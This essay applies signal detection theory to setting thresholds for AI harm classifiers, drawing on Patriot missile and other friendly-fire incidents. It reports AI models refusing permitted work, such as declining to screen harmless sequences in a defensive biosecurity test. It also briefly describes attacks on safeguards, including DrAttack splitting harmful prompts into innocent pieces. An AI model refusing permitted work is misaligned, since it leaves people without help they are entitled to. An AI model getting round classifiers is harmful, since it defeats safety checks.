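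The published error rates lead to nearly the same answer. On new data, the selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6 percent of short, direct attacks. If the two score distributions are equally wide, those rates give a d′ of 3.8, a c of 0.55 and a β of about 8.

Other developers use rules that don't include costs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two thresholds for each guard model. One maximises the Youden index (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), which always gives a β of 1. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the model misses none of them. Where over-refusal is the main worry, *ReGA* (2025) recommends a threshold that blocks none of the safe examples in the training data. The last two rules treat one kind of error as infinitely worse than the other, and a single mislabelled example can move either threshold a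 long way.

The most popular target is the highest F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Flagging one more request with a probability q of being harmful adds, on average, 2q to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current score. With an F1 of 0.95, the break-even probability is 0.475, which amounts to counting a miss as about as bad as 1.1 false alarms on the test set. Real traffic contains far less harm than test sets do, so the same threshold implies a very different trade-off between misses and false alarms there.

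| Rule | β | Implied price if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05% false refusals, d′ = 3 | 215 | 46 |
| Weights of Kramár and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 |
| Best Youden index | 1 | 10,000 |
| Best F1 of 0.95, half of test prompts harmful | 0.9 | 11,000 |

*AlignTree* (2025) uses a version of the F-score that can give extra weight to either recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) or precision (the share of flags that are correct). Whatever the weight, the number of false alarms that offset one more catch in the score still depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test.

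The same reasoning applies to models that refuse without an external classifier. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models in many ways and looked for versions that refused at least a target share of harmful Arabic prompts. Raising the target from 90 to 95 percent meant refusing another 7.8 to 23.4 percent of harmless prompts, and one model had no version that reached 95 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the stricter target makes sense only if a missed harm is as bad as roughly 16,000 to 47,000 false refusals. Zbib and colleagues leave the choice of target to whoever deploys the model.

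### What a false refusal costs

Friendly fire does harm well beyond the deaths it causes. The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted an Army list of other effects, including hesitation to operate in poor visibility, reluctance to call on supporting weapons, loss of initiative and too much supervision of units. Friendly fire also damages soldiers' morale more than enemy fire does, because they expect the enemy to shoot at them.

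These effects favor a higher threshold, but too high a threshold also gets soldiers killed. The office drew a curve of total losses against the strictness of measures to prevent friendly fire. Losses fall at first and then rise, because soldiers who are rarely allowed to shoot lose more people to the enemy. The curve is a sketch without data, so it doesn't show where losses are lowest. It does show that the aim should be to minimize total losses rather than friendly-fire deaths.

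False refusals also have indirect costs. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard model for Taiwan, mentions from field experience that they can substantially worsen the service for users and raise maintenance costs. A researcher refused several times may stop asking, even when the model would have answered the next question, or may switch to one with weaker safeguards. I know of no measurement of either effect.

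The burden of false alarms also falls very unevenly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent on a standard set of chemistry questions but 26 percent on a much harder set. Few users ask advanced chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic hides this difference. Capping the average rate at 0.05 percent could spare nearly everyone and still leave the model useless to some chemists.

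Some false refusals reduce safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested AI models on screening 200 sequences for danger, 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to examine 94 of the 200, including 37 harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 89, including 18 harmless ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Because the task was defensive, refusing to examine a toxin stand-in was as much a mistake as refusing a harmless sequence.

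A weight on an error rate reflects both how common the cases are and how bad each error is. To compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms a weight of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmless security questions. This difference can be fair to security specialists, depending on how common their questions are. If ordinary prompts are 25 times as common as security questions, the weights count each false refusal as equally bad. If they are 100 times as common, the weights count refusing a security specialist as four times worse.

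### What a refusal prevents

C_M is the harm that a refusal prevents. If the user could find the same answer in a textbook, a refusal prevents very little harm, however bad the user's plan. If nine in ten refused users would succeed anyway, C_M is a tenth of the harm they plan, and the threshold in the worked example should rise by 0.77.

Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 77 percent chance of failing, someone who made ten attempts would have a 93 percent chance of getting through at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and a good classifier can block thousands of variations on the same idea. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. The hit rate for single requests is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier hinders a determined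 attacker.

In combat, the harm from a miss also depends on the circumstances. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many American gunners in the Gulf War fired quickly on friendly vehicles when they were in no immediate danger themselves. They could see and shoot farther than the Iraqis, so waiting would have added little risk, and the office suggested that stricter rules might reduce total casualties in such conditions. It also noted, as a possible objection, that the plan to surround the Iraqi army might have failed if every unit had fought more slowly, so a delay that seems to add little risk for one tank crew can still do great harm to the whole force.

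Harms also differ greatly in severity. Suppose 99 in 100 harmful requests are each as bad as 100 false refusals, and the remaining one is as bad as 100,000. The average harmful request is then as bad as about 1,100 false refusals, and the one severe case accounts for nine-tenths of that. An operator who set the threshold for a typical harmful request would set it much too high. Averaging the best thresholds for mild and severe cases does not work either, because Lynn and colleagues show that varying a cost evenly around its average can move the best threshold unevenly.

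If a classifier can recognise the type of harm, a separate threshold for each type is better than one threshold based on an average. An operator could then accept many false refusals on questions about pathogens and very few on questions about petty fraud.

People often set these costs by the most recent disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the plane but had not judged it hostile. The next year the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, suggests that the first error made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire. Experiments show that people move their thresholds when the costs change, but McClelland has no measurements from the ships, and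 two incidents cannot establish a trend. A company that resets its classifier's threshold after every scandal still risks setting it badly, because a single incident is weak evidence of the average cost of an error.

### Does catastrophe justify refusing almost anything?

Some requests could contribute to a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, which would be worse than any number of false refusals. A classifier can never be certain that a request is innocent, so it seems that a model should refuse almost anything that carries the slightest risk.

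A rare but catastrophic harm can justify refusing many harmless requests. Suppose that 1 in 100 million requests comes from someone capable of causing a pandemic, and that missing that request is as bad as 10 billion false refusals. Then β is 0.01, and a classifier with a d′ of 3 should refuse 51 percent of harmless requests.

That calculation counts the whole cost of the pandemic as the cost of the answer. If the answer raises the chance of a pandemic by only 1 in 1,000, C_M falls to 10 million false refusals, β rises to 10, and the classifier should refuse 1.2 percent. However, nobody knows the true figure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the answer raises the risk by 1 in 10, and otherwise it raises it by 1 in 1,000. The average increase is then about 1 in 90, and the classifier should refuse about 7 percent. Uncertainty is a reason for more caution, but in this example it does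 not restore the original 51 percent.

The claim that no number of false refusals could be as bad as a catastrophe is harder to defend. Taken literally, it requires refusing everything, because any threshold that allows some requests also allows some risk. A company that releases a model has accepted that some finite number of false refusals would be as bad as a catastrophe. Someone could conclude that the company should not release the model, but that is a separate question from where to put the threshold.

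False refusals can also be serious. Vaccine developers and people who screen for dangerous sequences ask questions that look much like an attacker's. If refusing them makes a pandemic more likely or more deadly, wrongly refusing and wrongly answering can both be catastrophic, so the size of the disaster alone no longer determines the threshold.

The slight chance that any request is dangerous does not justify treating all requests alike. A request for a cake recipe has a likelihood ratio far below even a very low β. Such a low threshold is easiest to justify for a narrow group of subjects in which the model's help would make a real difference and a refusal does limited damage. Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5 fits that description fairly well, since users still received an answer from a weaker model. Similar blocking would be much harder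 to defend for chemistry homework or computer security, where defenders need the attackers' knowledge for their daily work.

### What threshold sweeps have found

Several recent studies that tried a range of thresholds on labelled prompts suggest that default settings are poor. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. Changing the threshold made little difference to Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model that flagged too much at most settings.

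A threshold that works well on average can fail badly against one kind of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.25, which gave its filter the best F1, worked for two common attacks but not for DrAttack, which breaks a harmful prompt into innocent-looking pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught every DrAttack prompt, and none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. Those harmless prompts were ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show how often the lower threshold would refuse borderline prompts. Even for ordinary prompts, zero errors in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent, or 15 false refusals for every harmful request at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The paper also reports that overall recall (the hit rate) fell from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall on the same prompts, so something else must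 explain the drop.

The same score can also mean different things in different languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 88 percent of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 44 percent in languages with little online text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A measure of harmfulness taken from the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the languages with little online text, but the scores were lower, so a threshold set on the widely used languages often missed harmful prompts. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

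Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, found a similar difference between types of request. Their detector screens requests that combine a picture with text. At a threshold of 0.4, with one of the two models they tested, it refused 5.5 percent of safe requests and missed at most 2 percent of most kinds of unsafe request. But it missed 14.5 percent of requests that paired an unsafe picture with harmless text. Changing the threshold mainly trades false refusals against misses of this kind, so the choice of threshold should depend largely on how severe those misses are.

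A sweep can find a best threshold only if the validation data include borderline cases, where changing the threshold can change the decision. *NEXUS* (2026), which checks the plans of AI agents, tried 25 weightings of the costs and got the same optimal threshold every time. Fixed rules flagged every unsafe plan in its artificial validation set whatever the threshold was, so all thresholds produced the same errors. The result therefore does not show that costs are unimportant.

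It also has to test the whole system. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found that the filter's best F1 came at a threshold of 0.60 when judged only on how well it classified prompts, but at 0.74 when judged on whether the user ended up with an answer. Part of this gap may arise because the first F1 covered only harmful prompts, while the second averaged harmful and harmless ones. The researchers also chose and scored both thresholds on the same 970 prompts.

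There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a miss by the filter often did no harm. Without the filter, the language model failed to answer 193 of the 720 harmful prompts, and when a researcher checked 40 of the answers it did give, six were safe. These harmless misses lower C_M and raise the best threshold. If the operator later replaced the language model with one that complied more readily, the same filter would need a lower threshold.

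## What a flag is worth when harm is rare

At the best threshold in the worked example, the classifier stops 77 of the 100 harmful requests in a million and refuses about 11,700 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are right. This is normal when harm is rare, even for a good classifier, and does not mean the threshold is wrong. American Patriot missile crews faced the same problem in Iraq in 2003. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, and two of the eleven targets the crews engaged were friendly jets.

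### The predictive value of a flag

The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate (p), the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all requests that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all requests that are flagged. In the worked example, p is 0.0001, H is 0.77 and F is about 0.0117. The numerator is then 0.000077 and the denominator about 0.0118, so the predictive value is 0.65 percent, meaning that 1 in 153 flagged requests is harmful.

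The flag is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by H / F, which is 66 here. But odds of 1 to 9,999 are so low that multiplying them by 66 leaves them at about 1 to 152. The same classifier at the same threshold looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
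| 1 in 100 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.65% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007% |

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the classifier would have to keep its hit rate and flag only 1 in 13,000 harmless requests for half of its flags to be right.

### Why mostly wrong flags can be worth having

In the example, a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals. The classifier refuses 152 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so the harm it prevents outweighs the false refusals.

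The best threshold depends on the least suspicious request that the classifier flags, not on the average one. That request has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, which is the break-even point, and every other flagged request has a higher chance. An operator who disliked how few flags were right could raise the threshold until half of them were, but the classifier would then stop only about 10 of the 100 harmful requests. Its errors would be as bad as about 90,000 false refusals, compared with 35,000 at the best threshold.

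The predictive value matters much more when a flag leads to something worse than a refusal. Suppose that wrongly closing a user's account is as bad as 100 false refusals, and that closing it prevents no more harm than a refusal would. Closing the account then makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 9 percent. After a single flag, that chance is only 0.65 percent, so the operator needs either more evidence or a separate, much higher threshold for closing accounts.

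### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and missile launchers. In the Iraq war its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the American Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

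In automatic mode, Patriot's computer fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thought the mode suited Safeguard well. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

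A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to a base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in accounts of the incident.

The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado after it appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery had queried it with a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no answer. The transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, but it was one of the features the computer used to identify missiles.

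The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria work like a low threshold. They add false alarms whether or not the enemy has the extra types of missile, but add correct detections only if it does.

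Other problems limited the crew's evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew could have waited for more evidence if they had a minute, but hardly if they had only ten seconds.

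US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the jet as an enemy. The Defense Science Board describes the event as an American aircraft firing on a battery mistaken for an enemy one, so Patriot's false alarm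 led to a second false alarm by the pilot.

After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's account, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre also identified the object as a missile, and seconds later a second battery detected it and concluded it was the target. Each report made the other operators more confident. The object was a Navy F/A-18. Two Patriot missiles were launched at it, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

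Agreement between observers is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. If each report were 100 times more likely with a real missile than without one, two independent reports together would be 10,000 times more likely. But the second report would add almost nothing if the same flaw in the radars or the software produced both.

Hawley's account suggests such a flaw. He writes that the missile track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, but the Patriot missile's seeker detected White's jet nearby. In Central Command's account, however, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and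 the centre ordered the launch.

Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so recordings cannot settle the matter. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battery that shot White down, also learned from unnamed sources that another battery had nearly fired on the second F/A-18 in the pair. That battery was farther back and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they checked the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the officers of the battery that had killed White saw fifteen missiles on their screen at once. They were free to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

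The Defense Science Board named three main weaknesses. The encrypted identification signal had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's operation was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with so many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley's study for the Army Research Laboratory came to a similar view. It also found that earlier tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but the Army had not passed this on in training, and crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

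### Eighteen percent of what?

Hawley's 2007 study gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate as 18 percent of engagements, because American units engaged nine missiles and two friendly jets. This is not the false-alarm rate. It is the share of firings that were mistakes, so the predictive value of a decision to fire was 82 percent. The false-alarm rate needs a different denominator, the number of friendly aircraft at which a crew might have fired:

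| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of engagements that hit friends | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Predictive value of a decision to fire | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| False-alarm rate per friendly sortie | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Friendly sorties per enemy missile engaged | 41,000 to 9 | about 4,600 |

Patriot wrongly shot down about 1 in every 20,500 friendly flights. Anthropic's latest classifier refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in real traffic, about ten times that rate, though flights and queries aren't directly comparable.

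The estimate is rough because, with only two events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000. Many of the flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, so the rate for those that did must be higher. Other flights passed several batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. That would make the rate per sighting about one in a million or less. The board warned that with so many sightings, even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown.

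Counting only shootdowns also misses the false alarms that ended without one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as writing that Patriot radars had locked on to quite a few allied aircraft, whose crews had to take evasive action and call frantically for someone to get the battery to break off.

The 18 percent figure depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on how Patriot performed. With everything else the same, the two mistaken shootdowns would have been 0.2 percent of engagements if Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and 100 percent if it had fired none. Similarly, if attackers sent half as many harmful requests to the classifier in the worked example, the share of its flags that are correct would fall from 0.65 to 0.33 percent, and someone watching only that number might wrongly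 conclude that the classifier had got worse.

### Was everything in the sky friendly?

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies so completely that any aircraft there was almost by definition American or British. He thought this base rate should have determined whether to fire, and he asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

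His premise is right, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If a crew had known that a contact was an aircraft, the chance that it was hostile would have been practically zero, and no evidence short of certainty could have justified firing. But in both shootdowns the crews thought they were firing at missiles, and Iraq did fire missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine and did not engage another six because of where they would land. The relevant base rate was therefore the share of contacts that were dangerous missiles, about 1 for every 4,600 friendly flights.

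Whether such a low base rate rules out firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that a mistaken shot kills two people and that a missile that gets through kills 20 on average. Firing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds 1 in 11. Raising that chance from 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 11 requires a radar picture about 460 times as probable for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. This standard is demanding, but a radar that can measure speed and trace a path back to a launch point could meet it.

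Coyle's argument works much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon usually launched from aircraft, and Iraq had no aircraft in the air. A crew should have needed very strong evidence to believe that such a missile was coming, but the computer's criteria could be met with very little. The F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile, which Iraq was firing. Riggs's sources said the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. In that case, the base rate was a good reason to check the object's speed before firing, but not to dismiss the warning.

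Coyle also said that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much stricter rules. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the new rule practically took Patriot out of the war. The rule prevented further false alarms, but it would also have prevented most hits. This happened to do no harm, because there were no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

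### Later shootdowns

Friendly aircraft still outnumbered enemy missiles, but less heavily, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had attacked the ship's group with drones and cruise missiles that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings the Navy published a year later. Two jets were returning to their carrier when the crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired on both. The two men in the first jet ejected safely, and the missile aimed at the second passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

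The ship's identification system had failed without the sailors on watch knowing. The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had also been breaking down. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not support firing. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

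Less is certain about the two incidents of 2026. At the start of March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*). Both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but had not explained it when *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) appeared a few days later. Some anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, while others suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributed the loss of the F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defences without giving a cause.

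On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that another American aircraft wrongly targeted it after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet, and the full investigation is still under way. None of these accounts gives the number of friendly flights, so we cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from them as we can for 2003.

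### From a balanced test to real traffic

Developers often test harm classifiers on sets where about half of the prompts are harmful, so flags look far more reliable than they will be in use. Of the XSTest prompts that the filter Jev blocked, 88 percent were harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 prompts were harmful and the filter's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocked prompts would be harmful.

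That second figure is probably too pessimistic, because few real prompts are as borderline as the safe ones in XSTest. Kramár and colleagues provide a better guide because they measured their cyberattack detector's false alarms on ordinary coding prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 flag in 78 would be right, given the detector's error rates on ordinary coding prompts and direct attacks. At the same base rate, Anthropic's classifier, which refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries, would refuse five harmless queries for every harmful one, even if it stopped every harmful query.

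A classifier's scores need the same adjustment. Suppose that a score of 0.9 means that, in the test, 90 percent of requests with that score were harmful. If a share t of the test requests were harmful and a share p of the real ones are, the operator can convert the odds as follows:

real odds = test odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [t / (1 − t)]

For a test that is half harmful and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this means dividing the odds by 9,999:

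| Score on the balanced test | Chance of harm in real traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

With the correction, the break-even chance of 1 in 1,001 corresponds to a test score of about 0.91, so the threshold should go there. The correction doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it leaves the order of the requests unchanged.

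The correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, and that real traffic differs from the test only in its proportions of harmful and harmless requests. The first assumption is hard to check at the top of the scale. Only 1 in 10,000 requests that score 0.9999 should be harmless, so the operator would need tens of thousands of labelled requests with that score to confirm it. The second fails if the harmless half of the test consists of trick questions while harmless real requests are about recipes and homework, or if real attackers use disguises that the test lacks. In those cases, adjusting the base rate will not correct the scores.

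### Why the true rate is hard to measure

Operators also need the base rate to use the formula, but they rarely know it. They could label a random sample of requests, but if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful requests. They would need to label roughly a million requests to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent.

Even a million labels may not be enough if some are wrong. Suppose reviewers mistake 1 in 1,000 harmless requests for harmful ones, which would be excellent given how little the wording reveals about a user's purpose. In a million requests, they would wrongly label about 1,000 as harmful, in addition to the 100 that really are, and the estimate would be eleven times the true figure.

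It is also hard to tell from the number of flags whether anyone is sending harmful requests. The classifier in the worked example flags 1.176 percent of all requests, and would flag 1.168 percent if none were harmful. A slight change in what harmless users ask about, such as more chemistry questions during exam week, could easily hide that difference.

Reviewers could instead check every flagged request and count the harmful ones. In the example, they would find 77 in a million requests, which is a minimum because the classifier missed some. Dividing by the hit rate of 77 percent gives the correct total of 100. But the hit rate comes from tests with attacks that the developers knew about. If the classifier caught only 20 percent of what real attackers send, 77 detections would imply 385 harmful requests, and reviewers could not find out about the other 308 from the flagged requests.

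## How expectations move the decision

Operators rarely know how common harm is, just as soldiers rarely know how many of the people ahead of them are hostile, but both act on their expectations. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) gives the example of a pilot who hears in a briefing that only enemy forces are north of a certain river. The pilot may then fire too early at the first possible target there.

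If the briefing is right, firing early is sensible, because a base rate of 100 percent makes β zero and the pilot needs no evidence from the target. But if even 5 percent of the vehicles north of the river are friendly, and hitting a friend is 20 times as bad as missing an enemy, β is about 1. The pilot should then demand as much evidence as if friends and enemies were equally common and both errors equally bad.

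Greitzer and Andrews believe that expectations played a major part in a 2003 attack near Nasiriyah, Iraq. A Marine captain gave two American A-10 jets blanket approval to attack an area without realising that dozens of Marines were there. The pilots said they could make out white pickup trucks but not the Marines' green armoured vehicles, two of which they attacked. Ten Marines died, some possibly from enemy fire. The case fits the explanation, but the pilots also had a poor view, so nobody can tell how much the captain's approval contributed. Researchers can separate the two effects in an experiment by changing the share of enemies while keeping the view the same.

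### Friends, enemies and hats

In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), students at a New Zealand university used infrared guns to clear one floor of a building. Nine research assistants waited in separate areas, and those playing enemies wore hats. Both friends and enemies aimed at the student and fired after about a second. Each student met 36 people in each of three conditions, which differed in the share of enemies. Eight students took part, but one did not follow the instructions, which left seven.

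In the second experiment, 13 students stood in a hallway and watched a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, a person in a balaclava and a cap stepped into it for a second and a half. A cap worn backwards meant an enemy. Each student saw 180 appearances that were mostly by enemies and 180 that were mostly by friends.

| Experiment | Share of enemies | Friends shot | Enemies not shot |
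|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Building, 7 students | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Building, 7 students | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |

In the building, friendly fire barely rose when the share of enemies went from 11 to 50 percent, then jumped to 23.5 percent when the share reached 89 percent. Each step multiplies the odds of meeting an enemy by about eight, so someone with constant sensitivity should move the threshold equally far both times. Going by the false-alarm rates, the students moved it by about 0.1 standard deviations the first time and 0.9 the second. However, the 23.5 percent rate comes from only about 28 encounters with friends, four per student, and the students differed greatly.

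The doorway result is much firmer. The difference in friendly fire was 31.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 42. The students also fired faster when most people were enemies, taking 1.11 seconds on average compared with 1.25. In a computer version, they had to pull the trigger for some digits and not for others. They wrongly fired at 55.4 percent of the non-target digits when 89 percent of all digits were targets, compared with 0.3 percent when 11 percent were. *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) evidently describes the same doorway experiment, so it is not a replication.

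None of these students were soldiers, and they had little or no experience with guns. Soldiers might make fewer such mistakes because of their training, or they might make more because they fire faster.

### Did the threshold move too far?

The average rates in the doorway experiment give a rough estimate of the students' sensitivity and criterion. The last row of the table gives the best criterion for someone with that sensitivity who considers both errors equally bad.

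| | 11% enemies | 89% enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Best criterion for equal costs | +0.5 | −0.7 |

The students lowered their criterion by about 1.0 when enemies were common rather than rare, close to the 1.2 that the theory recommends. In both conditions they were more willing to shoot than they should have been if the two errors were equally bad. When enemies were rare, they acted as if missing an enemy were about eight times as bad as shooting a friend. When enemies were common, they acted as if it were about three times as bad.

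But sensitivity also seems to have fallen. If it had stayed at 4.5, lowering the criterion by 1.0 would have raised friendly fire from 1.2 percent to about 11 percent, far below the 32.7 percent that Wilson and colleagues observed.

The d′ of 4.5 is uncertain because it depends on about three missed enemies. It would have been 4.9 with one miss and 4.3 with six, so this uncertainty alone does not remove the difference. A d′ calculated from group averages can also differ from the average of the students' individual d′ values.

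The misses when enemies were common are a bigger problem. There were about 12 in 2,080 appearances, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that students sometimes rested briefly during the firearm task. A resting student misses an enemy wherever the threshold is. If resting caused all 12 misses, sensitivity could have stayed at 4.5. The rise in friendly fire would then mean that the students moved the threshold by 1.8, about twice as far as they should have.

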